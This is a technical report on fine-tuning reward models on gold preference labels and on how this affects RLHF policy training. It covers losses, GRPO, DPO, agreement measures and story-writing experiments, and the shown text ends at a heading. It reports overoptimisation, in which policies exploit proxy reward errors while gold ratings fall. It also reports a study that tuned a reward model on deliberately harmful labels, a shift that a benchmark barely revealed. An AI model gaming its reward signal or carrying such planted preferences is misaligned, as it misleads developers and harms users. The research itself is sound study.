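# Fine-tuning reward models on gold preference labels: agreement gains and their effect on policy training

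## What are proxy and gold rewards, and why fine-tune one on the other?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Most people can recognise a good short story or a helpful answer, for example, but nobody can write down a formula for one. The model being trained is called the policy. It produces responses to prompts, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings usually come from a second model, the reward model, which a developer has trained to imitate the judgement that matters. The reward model is also called a proxy because it stands in for that judgement. The judgement it imitates is called the gold standard, or gold, and gold labels record that judgement for particular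 responses.

Developers fine-tune a general-purpose reward model on gold preference labels so that it agrees with those labels more often. They hope that a proxy closer to gold will produce a better policy when used for training, but the evidence for that is mixed.

### Why not train on the judgement itself?

Training a policy requires more judgments than people can practically provide. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and said the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

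In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Each training step used 192 prompts with two responses apiece, and the main runs lasted about 460 steps, so one run produced about 88,000 pairs to compare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on collecting preference data, had fewer than twenty annotators, who labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Labelling one run at that pace would take 29 to 44 weeks. The labels would cost at most about $62,000, but time is the larger obstacle. The policy must finish step 199 before it can write the stories for step 200, so nobody can label them in advance, and training would have to pause while people read. Human labels can also cost far more than this. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as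 one of the smaller ones.

A reward model needs labels only for training and can then rate any number of new responses, though running it still takes computing power. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used four eight-GPU machines for the policy and another four for the reward models that wrote out their reasoning.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

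Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the rater preferred this second answer. A preference label is only relative. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, and the reward model can still learn from the comparison.

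To turn such pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and write $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response. The probability of the observed choice is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

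and the training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the gap to 3, the loss falls to 0.05. If the label were reversed, the original scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order. Only differences enter the formula, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1.

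These numbers come from a scalar reward model, which is a language model whose final layer has been replaced by a small linear layer that outputs one number per response. A generative reward model keeps its ability to write and gives its judgement as text. *RRC* (2026), a paper on how to build rewards from generative models, treats these as the two mainstream designs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes scalar models because a single number doesn't show which qualities of a response earned it. This report distinguishes two forms of generative reward model. An answer-only judge writes its verdict immediately, for example the letter of the better response or a score from 0 to 9, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first.

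### How a reward model steers a policy

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest scorer. The selected responses still follow a different distribution from the policy's own. This change is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probability after selection and their probability under the policy. For best-of-n, the formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16. Reaching a much larger divergence takes a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went up to n = 12,500, a divergence of roughly 8.4, and needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score the answers to 1,000 prompts.

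Policy-gradient training changes the weights themselves. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the response more or less likely according to the score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, limits the size of each update. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as well, so that the policy does not wander far from its starting point:

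$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers a response's reward by about 0.5 if the response has become 150 times as likely as it was under the initial policy. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

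Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that grades on a curve. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}.$$

If three answers score 4, 6 and 8, training encourages the last, discourages the first and does neither to the middle one. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 would have the same effect. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and had the judge mark each from 0 to 9. For a finer signal, they averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward was 7.4. They mostly avoided pairwise judges here because eight answers make 28 possible pairs, which would take more computation to judge.

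Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no score at all, only a ranking of two responses. Write $y^+$ for the one ranked higher, $y^-$ for the other, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

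This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun derive it from the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which assigns each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO samples two new responses from the current policy at every step and has the reward model rank them, so the reward model continually ranks text that nobody has labelled. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, showing each pair to the judge in both orders and dropping it when the two verdicts cancelled out.

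All four methods favour outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. The same can happen with best-of-n as n grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect systematically and found it under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

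### Where gold comes from

The original kind of gold label comes from paid human annotators, who read two responses and mark the better one. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, so when a proxy disagrees with some of these labels, the cause may only be noise in the labels.

Votes are a cheaper but less direct measure of preference. LitBench, the dataset used in the story-writing experiments, pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more votes as preferred, after filtering on criteria such as vote margin, posting time and length. A pair can be labeled this way even if no reader compared the two stories.

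Verified answers are available when a program can check the response. In mathematics, a correct solution can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Lambert gives another example, a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. A developer with such a checker can often train the policy directly on its results instead of using a proxy, so most work on reward models concerns tasks that no program can check.

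The last kind of gold reward comes from a larger model whose judgments researchers treat as correct. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, with proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, and fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. Raychev and colleagues combined two kinds of gold reward by training a 32-billion-parameter judge on the Reddit votes, freezing it, and using it as gold for everything afterwards.

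Researchers could train the policy directly on the gold model, but they deliberately use a proxy instead to imitate the usual situation, in which gold is a person and only a proxy is practical to use in the training loop. Using a model as the gold standard lets them score every new output of every policy. Gao and colleagues needed this because they had to measure small differences at many points along each run. The same gold model also labels the reward model's training data and grades the finished policy, so a drop in the grade cannot come from a change of raters.

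The design gives up a direct connection with people, so a high score from a learned gold model does not show that people would prefer the policy's output. The 32-billion-parameter gold model agrees with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but those stories were written by people, not by the policy. Synthetic labels are also more consistent than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement.

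### From gold labels to a trained policy

The practice has a fixed order, which the story-writing experiments illustrate.

1. Gold labels a set of pairs. The 32-billion-parameter judge relabelled pairs of human-written stories: 21,827 for training and 1,000 to hold back.
2. The developer tunes the reward model on the training portion. Here that meant answer-only and reasoning judges at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.
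3. The tuned model judges the held-back pairs. How often, or how closely, it matches gold there is its static agreement.
4. The policy trains on other prompts, with the reward model ranking or scoring its responses. Raychev and colleagues took these prompts from a separate collection of writing prompts and set out to exclude any that appeared in LitBench.
5. Gold rates the resulting policy. Every ten steps the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and gold compared them in pairs.

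The ratings in the last step are gold Elo, a scale borrowed from chess and fitted to wins and losses. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Ratings can be compared only within one fitted set, so a policy at 900 in one set is not necessarily better than a policy at 700 in another. Liu and colleagues followed the same sequence of steps with general instructions instead of stories, but had gold score each response to 1,000 test prompts individually.

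Does tuning on gold labels raise the reward model's agreement with gold, and does the policy trained on the tuned model then get better gold ratings? Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because the two measurements use different text. In the story experiments, static agreement is measured on pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote. During training, the reward model must rank stories by a policy that changes with every update, partly in response to the reward model's own rankings. This change in the text being ranked is called distribution shift, and a fixed test set doesn't measure it.

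## How is a reward model fine-tuned on gold labels, and how much agreement does it gain?

How developers fine-tune a reward model on gold labels depends on what the model outputs. They train a scalar model on the gap between its scores for the two responses, and they train an answer-only judge to output the letter of the better response. They reward a reasoning judge when its reasoning ends in the same verdict as the gold label, and some first train it to copy the gold labeler's reasoning.

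Fine-tuning a reward model on gold labels usually raises static agreement, sometimes by a large amount. The size of the gain depends heavily on the source of the labels and on how closely the training examples resemble the test examples.

### Training on scores and verdicts

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes a typical recipe for a scalar model. The model takes a prompt and a response, and a learned vector $w$ turns its final activation at the last token, $h$, into a score, $r = w^\top h$. Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on each labelled pair. Puri and Prakash started from already trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. One pass through 1,000 pairs, 16 at a time, took about 63 updates. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced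 the story dataset, instead updated every weight, using 43,827 pairs. On a machine with eight GPUs, this took from three hours for a 1-billion-parameter model to a day for an 8-billion-parameter one.

An answer-only judge keeps its ordinary output layer. Its prompt contains the instruction and both responses and asks for the letter A or B, and training raises the probability of the letter that gold chose. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that this is nearly the same training as for a scalar model. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the judge's raw outputs for the two letters, before it converts them to probabilities, and suppose gold prefers A. They give gold's letter a weight of $1-\epsilon$ and the other letter a weight of $\epsilon$, a technique called label smoothing. The loss becomes

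$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B).$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that it uses the gap between two outputs instead of the gap between two scores. With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the judge gives the gold label's letter a probability of 90%, so training stops pushing the judge towards certainty, which is sensible when some labels are wrong.

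A judge that sees two responses at once may favour whichever comes first. Raychev and colleagues countered this by including every training pair twice, once in each order, so that position could not predict the label. The judge can also read both orders when scoring. *GRAM* calculates a response's reward by averaging the probability that it beats a reference response when shown first and the probability that it does so when shown second. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.7.

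The order of the two responses can distort gold's labels too. Raychev and colleagues had gold judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdicts cancelled, as they also did during policy training. If one verdict was unreadable, the other alone decided the label, so gold was not necessarily consistent on every pair they kept. The filter also does not remove any bias that gold shows in both orders, such as a preference for a particular style.

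### Rewarding a reasoning judge for the right verdict

Reasoning judges pose a different problem, because gold labels mark which response is better but don't show what the reasoning should look like. GRPO avoids this problem by treating the judge as a policy. Raychev and colleagues sampled eight completions for each prompt, each containing reasoning and a verdict, and gave a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the gold label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then subtracted the group's average from each reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight completions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

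They also tried to reward consistency. The code took a majority vote among the eight completions for each order of a pair, and if both majorities were correct, every correct completion earned an extra point. This bonus turned out to have almost no effect. Within one group, it changes the rewards from $a_i$, which is 0 or 1, to $c\,a_i$, where $c$ is 2 if the group earned the bonus and 1 if it did not. The group's mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so it drops out of the advantage:

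$$\frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar a}{c\,\text{std}(\mathbf{a})} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{\text{std}(\mathbf{a})}.$$

In the example above, the six correct completions would now earn 2 instead of 1. The mean rises from 0.75 to 1.5 and the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.87, so the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73. The cancellation is not quite exact, but only because the code adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Raychev and colleagues point this out and do not attribute any of the judge's improvement to the bonus.

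Rewarding only the verdict has another weakness. A judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with 12,000 examples for which people had written critiques. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then checks the judge's critique against the list and counts the points that match ($m$), the points that are missing ($u$) and the points that the critique gets wrong ($e$). The quality of the critique is

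$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's reward is 1 plus a multiple of $q$ for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one, so good reasoning raises the reward only when the verdict is correct. When every completion in a group is wrong, the judge revises one using the list, but without seeing the label, to give GRPO different rewards to compare.

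A 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 65.9% with GRPO on verdicts alone, and to 69.2% with the full method. Li and colleagues also use a form of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Under that form, the consistency bonus would have doubled the weight of pairs judged correctly in both orders instead of cancelling.

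### Copying gold's reasoning first

If gold is a model that writes out its reasoning, the judge can learn from that reasoning directly. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at length about each response and give it a score from 0 to 9. Their reasoning judges first learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the score, a form of training known as distillation. GRPO followed, with a reward that depended on how far the judge's score $\hat s$ lay from gold's score $s$:

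$$r(s, \hat s) = \frac{81 - (\hat s - s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the score was invalid. The number 81 is the largest possible squared error, from a judge that gives 0 where gold gives 9 or the reverse. Suppose gold gives a response 7 and the judge gives it 4. The squared error is 9, so the reward is 72/81, or 0.89. A judge that gave 6 would get 0.99.

These rewards look almost equal, but GRPO magnifies the differences within a group. If four completions give scores of 7, 7, 6 and 4 when gold's score is 7, their advantages are 0.66, 0.66, 0.40 and −1.72. Training therefore encourages even the score of 6 and strongly discourages the score of 4. An invalid output lowers the reward by nearly two points, compared with only 0.11 for a three-mark error, so any group that contains one mostly teaches the judge to finish its answer properly. This fits what Liu and colleagues observed. After distillation,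 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping. GRPO cut that to under 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the second stage's improvement to this reduction.

### The data behind the two main studies

Raychev and colleagues trained the gold judge and the proxies on data from LitBench's 43,827 training pairs. They held back the first 1,000 pairs, trained gold on the next 21,000, and used gold to label pairs for the proxies. The proxies trained on 21,827 pairs, exactly the number left over, which suggests that they shared no training pairs with gold. To make gold, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as an answer-only judge through supervised training on 42,000 examples, two for each pair. The proxies were smaller Qwen3 models. Answer-only proxies learned through supervised training and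 reasoning proxies through GRPO, so any difference between the two may come from the training method rather than the reasoning.

Some stories in the held-back pairs may also have appeared in training, paired with different stories. LitBench's training pairs contain only 50,309 different stories, so many stories appear more than once, and Raychev and colleagues split the data by pair rather than by story.

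Liu and colleagues used a much broader range of tasks. They took 100,000 items from the preference data for Tulu 3, an open project on training language models. Each item has an instruction and two responses, and they used only items whose responses came from a varied pool of models. After filtering, about 164,000 scored examples remained. Their answer-only judges were Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the compute needed for reasoning limited the reasoning judges to 8 billion. They tested agreement on 738 examples from the same source. They chose a gold model from outside the Qwen3 family because judges from the same family might share its preferences. That risk remains in the story experiments, where the gold model and every proxy are Qwen3 models.

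### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure of agreement on pairs is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model ranks the response preferred in the gold label higher. Random guessing gives 50%.

Scores from 0 to 9 need a measure that penalises a miss of six marks more than a miss of one. Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

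$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same response. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, whichever responses they belong to. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and Liu and colleagues multiply it by 100. Suppose the gold scores for four responses are 8, 7, 3 and 2, and the judge's scores are 7, 7, 4 and 2. Then $D_o$ is 0.5 and $D_e$ is about 12.6, so alpha is 0.96.

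Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently too strict. If the judge gave 6, 5, 1 and 0, each two marks below gold, alpha would drop to 0.77 even though the ranking would be perfect. This error would not affect GRPO training, because GRPO compares only the responses within a group. Some of the improvement in alpha may therefore make no difference to the policy.

Accuracy and alpha use different scales. When each answer in a pair is correct about half the time, alpha is roughly twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy corresponds to an alpha of about 0.80.

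### How much agreement rises

The table gives agreement before and after tuning. Alpha is multiplied by 100.

| Gold | Reward model and tuning | Measure | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B story judge | 4B reasoning, STaR | Accuracy | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| 32B story judge | 4B reasoning, distillation | Accuracy | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| 32B story judge | 4B reasoning, GRPO | Accuracy | 60.0% | 83.2% |
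| gpt-oss-120b | 14B answer-only, scores | Alpha | 41.73 | 87.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14B answer-only, scores, with rubrics | Alpha | 60.90 | 89.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8B answer-only, pairs | Accuracy | 79.8% | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8B reasoning, pairs | Accuracy | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Reddit votes | 8B scalar, trained on stories | Accuracy | 58.1% (as a prompted judge) | 78% |
| Reddit votes | 4B reasoning, GRPO on mixed data | Accuracy | 62.8% | 63.3% |
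| Reddit votes | 12B reasoning, GRPO on mixed data | Accuracy | 67.0% | 66.7% |

The first three rows compare ways of tuning the same judge. In STaR, the model writes its own reasoning and trains on the attempts that reached the right verdict. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so STaR's gain could easily be chance, while GRPO's 23-point gain could not. Raychev and colleagues also found that reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at all five sizes, and that a majority vote over several completions raised agreement slightly further.

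Distillation probably did poorly because the judge was trained on reasoning from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Gold was an answer-only judge, so it had no reasoning to copy. Fein and colleagues also got poor results when they trained judges on explanations written by GPT-4.1. Those judges matched the Reddit votes 72% of the time, little better than GPT-4.1's own 70%, while judges trained to give only the verdict reached 78%. Liu and colleagues were able to train on gold's own reasoning. Their reasoning judges reached an alpha of 85.94 at 4 billion parameters and 89.34 at 8 billion, compared with 85.10 and 85.99 for GRPO without distillation.

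The jump from 41.73 to 87.82 is the largest in the table, but part of it probably comes from learning how gold uses the ten-point scale. Even the smaller 8B judge, before any tuning, picked gold's preferred response in 79.8% of pairs, which would correspond to an alpha of about 60. The results with rubrics, lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction, also suggest this. Rubrics raised the untuned judge's alpha by 19 points but the tuned judge's by only 2, so tuning seems to have taught the judge most of what the rubrics contain. On pairs, tuning cut the answer-only judge's error rate from 20.2% to 10.0% and the reasoning judge's from 15.0% to 5.2%.

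Gains against people's votes are less predictable. Fein and colleagues' scalar model gained about 20 points, while GRPO in Li and colleagues' experiments barely changed the 4B judge's accuracy and slightly lowered the 12B judge's. The training data may explain part of the difference, since Fein and colleagues used only stories and Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs that mixed stories with code, mathematics, safety and general conversation. Li and colleagues' judges also wrote a critique before each verdict, which may have contributed. Their full method did somewhat better, reaching 65.7% and 69.6% on the story votes, but fell well short of 78%.

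### What 83% agreement with gold is worth

A proxy can inherit gold's mistakes and add its own. Gold matched the Reddit votes on 79% of the held-back pairs, and the 4B judge matched gold on 83.2%. The judge matches the vote in two cases: when it agrees with gold and gold is right, or when it disagrees with gold and gold is wrong. If the judge's disagreements with gold were unrelated to gold's mistakes, the total would be

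$$0.832 \times 0.79 + 0.168 \times 0.21 = 0.657 + 0.035 = 0.692,$$

or about 69%. For the untuned judge, which matched gold on 60.0% of pairs, the same sum gives about 56%. A gain of 23 points against gold would thus be worth about 13 points against the votes.

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. A judge is most likely to disagree with gold when two stories are close in quality, and gold is less reliable on those pairs as well. Let $g$ be the share of these disputed pairs on which gold matches the vote. The judge's accuracy against the votes is then

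$$0.79 - 0.168\,(2g - 1).$$

If gold does no better than chance on the disputed pairs ($g = 0.5$), the judge matches the votes 79% of the time, as often as gold does. The judge's rate could be as low as 62%, if gold matches the votes on every disputed pair, or as high as 96%, if gold matches them on none.

Gold's 79% agreement with the votes and the judge's 83.2% agreement with gold were measured on the same 1,000 pairs of stories. The two tests are therefore not independent, and both figures may shift together if those pairs happen to be unusually easy or hard. Because every pair has both a vote and a gold label, the proxy's agreement with the votes could be counted directly instead of estimated.

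No such calculation is possible for the judges tuned on gpt-oss-120b without a separate measurement of how often gpt-oss-120b agrees with people.

### How many labels, and what to start from

Early developers of reward models collected many human labels for a single task. *GRAM* (Wang and colleagues) cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) as an example of how much task-specific data and training this required. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed a way to use fewer human labels. They trained the model first on votes from public forums such as StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and then on human preference labels. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this preference pretraining made small sets of human labels more effective, but that the experiments used only 5,000 human-labelled examples and tested the model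 on the same kind of data.

*WorldPM* pretrained scalar reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers in which one answer had more net votes than the other. It then fine-tuned them on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 preference labels. Pretraining improved results by more than 5% in many test categories. The benefit was greatest when labels were scarce, with gains above 10% in some categories, and it grew with the scale of pretraining.

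More pretraining on forum votes steadily improved the models' ability to spot responses with planted errors or irrelevant content, and larger models also improved on questions with checkable answers, but there was no such trend on subjective preferences. *WorldPM* suggests this is because some of the subjective tests favour a particular style, such as longer responses, while pretraining made the models more neutral about style. More forum votes may therefore be a poor substitute for gold labels on tasks like story writing, where the labels mostly record taste.

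The choice of forum also mattered. In a smaller comparison with 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on StackExchange matched users' preferences between chatbot answers 62.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for one trained on general Reddit votes. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave similar agreement, 62.9%.

*WorldPM* also reports that a policy trained with GRPO on rewards from its pretrained and preference-tuned reward model scored 4 to 8% higher on Alibaba's in-house evaluations than one from a pipeline without WorldPM. The comparison measures the value of the pretraining, but it does not show how much the policy gained from the later tuning on preference labels.

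Training first on responses that nobody has compared also reduces the need for labels. *GRAM* first trains the model to write two responses to a prompt, which needs no preference labels, and then trains it to choose between them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, this method beat an ordinary scalar model by 11.0 points and an ordinary generative one by 5.1 points on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. A follow-up, *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), has the model label new pairs itself and adds them to its training data.

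More labels do not always help, because their quality matters too. Fein and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter scalar model on three versions of the Reddit votes. The first had 395,000 pairs and ignored posting time, and accuracy levelled off at 65%. The second had 1.03 million pairs and took account of posting time but not length. Accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model scored the longer story higher in most cases. The third had only 43,827 pairs but gave better results than either. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so this version kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the newer one. It also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* filtered its pairs on a far larger scale, keeping 26 million of 40 million after language models had screened them under guidance from human annotators.

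Tuning may need little data if the starting model is capable and the labels are consistent. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 300 steps of GRPO raised a 4B judge's agreement with gold labels from 59.7% to 82.3%. At their usual rate of 16 prompts a step, the run would have used 4,800 prompts, about a ninth of those available.

### Outside the training domain

Fine-tuning on a small set of labels can also change a reward model's judgements in domains the labels don't cover. Puri and Prakash tuned a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, deliberately labelling the harmful response as better. They then tested it on advice in seven other domains, such as law, home repairs and relationships. Before tuning, the model never scored the harmful response higher. Afterwards, it did so in 86.0% of cases when tuned on the medical labels and 97.3% when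 tuned on the financial ones. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still above that of another untuned model in the same series, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could easily miss the change.

These labels were deliberately wrong, but harmless labels also had side effects. In a control experiment, both responses in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the label favoured the more polite one. After tuning on these labels, the model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs across all eight domains, up from zero. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice also shrank from 37 points to 3. The gap doesn't directly measure accuracy, because tuning compressed the model's scores in general, but a change of scale alone wouldn't explain the new errors.

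Generative judges may transfer better than scalar ones, though the advantage isn't guaranteed. In a preliminary experiment for *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same general preference data. The scalar model was more accurate on held-out examples from that data, but the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench. When Li and colleagues trained their 4B judge to imitate human critiques from a single dataset, its accuracy hardly changed on that dataset's test but fell from 52.3% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2. The 12B judge improved on both.

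Writing is hard to judge for reward models not tuned for it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing models on subjective writing preferences and found that reward models averaged 58.2% accuracy, while general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Accuracy also varied widely by genre. OpenAI's o3 model, at its high setting, chose the preferred poem 72.0% of the time but the preferred script only 21.7% of the time.

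The most relevant test for policy training is whether a reward model tuned on human writing still works on text written by a model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their tuned 8B scalar reward model to pick the best and worst story in each set. Ten to thirteen people compared each pair, choosing the story the reward model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untuned judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance.

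The tuned model's preferences therefore partly carried over, but 57% is far below the 78% it achieved on stories by Reddit users. Part of the drop may come from the raters, since one person's choice is noisier than a total of many votes. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than a typical pair, if the reward model ranked them correctly.

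## Do policies trained on a gold-tuned reward model beat those trained on an untuned one?

Policies trained on a gold-tuned reward model usually beat those trained on an untuned one when each is compared at its best. In the story-writing experiments, policies reached much higher gold ratings when their reward models had been tuned. The lead did not always last until the end of training, and in a comparison on mathematics the untuned reward model produced the better policy. Few researchers have compared the two directly, so the answer rests on a handful of training runs.

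### The story-writing comparison

Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy four times with online DPO, changing only the judge. They used a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge once as released and once after tuning on gold labels, and did the same with a reasoning judge. Gold compared snapshots of the policies taken every ten steps, and each snapshot $i$ received a gold Elo rating $R_i$. The fit assumes that snapshot $i$ beats snapshot $j$ with probability

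$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, in different units. The ratings are fitted to make the recorded results most probable, with one snapshot's rating fixed at zero because only differences between ratings affect the predicted win rates. If there were just two snapshots, one that won 75 of 100 comparisons would be rated 191 points above the other.

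The table gives the gold ratings and the win rates that the formula implies for the tuned judge's policy.

| Judge | When | Tuned | Untuned | Gap | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Each run's peak | 961 | 476 | +485 | 94% |
| Reasoning | Each run's peak | 803 | 542 | +261 | 82% |
| Reasoning | Step 450 | 577 | 414 | +163 | 72% |
| Reasoning | Step 460 | 501 | 542 | −41 | 44% |

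The tuned answer-only setting peaks at 961 in this set of four runs and at 1,488 in a larger fit that covers all the tuned configurations.

With answer-only judges, the tuned judge's policy stayed ahead of the untuned judge's policy throughout the shared training period. With reasoning judges, the tuned judge's policy peaked at step 320. By step 460 its gold rating had fallen from 803 to 501, while the tuned judge's rating of it had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. The judge's ratings imply that the policy at step 460 would beat the policy at step 320 about 72% of the time, but the gold ratings imply it would win only 15% of the time. This is overoptimisation, and a developer who watched only the judge's ratings would have seen no sign of it.

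The untuned reasoning judge's policy overtook the tuned judge's policy at step 460, when it reached its highest rating, 542. Ten steps earlier, it was at 414 and the tuned judge's policy was at 577. Such large swings between neighbouring snapshots suggest that a 41-point lead at one step means little. However, the tuned judge's policy had clearly fallen a long way from its peak.

Whether the peak or the final rating matters more depends on whether the developer can find the peak. Raychev and colleagues found it by using gold to rate every snapshot, but a developer whose gold labels come from a group of people could do this only occasionally. Picking the highest of about 47 ratings favours snapshots that were lucky in their comparisons, so each peak rating is probably a little too high, although this affects tuned and untuned runs alike. Across eight settings with tuned judges, policies lost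 an average of 60 points between the peak and final snapshots with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

### What single runs can show

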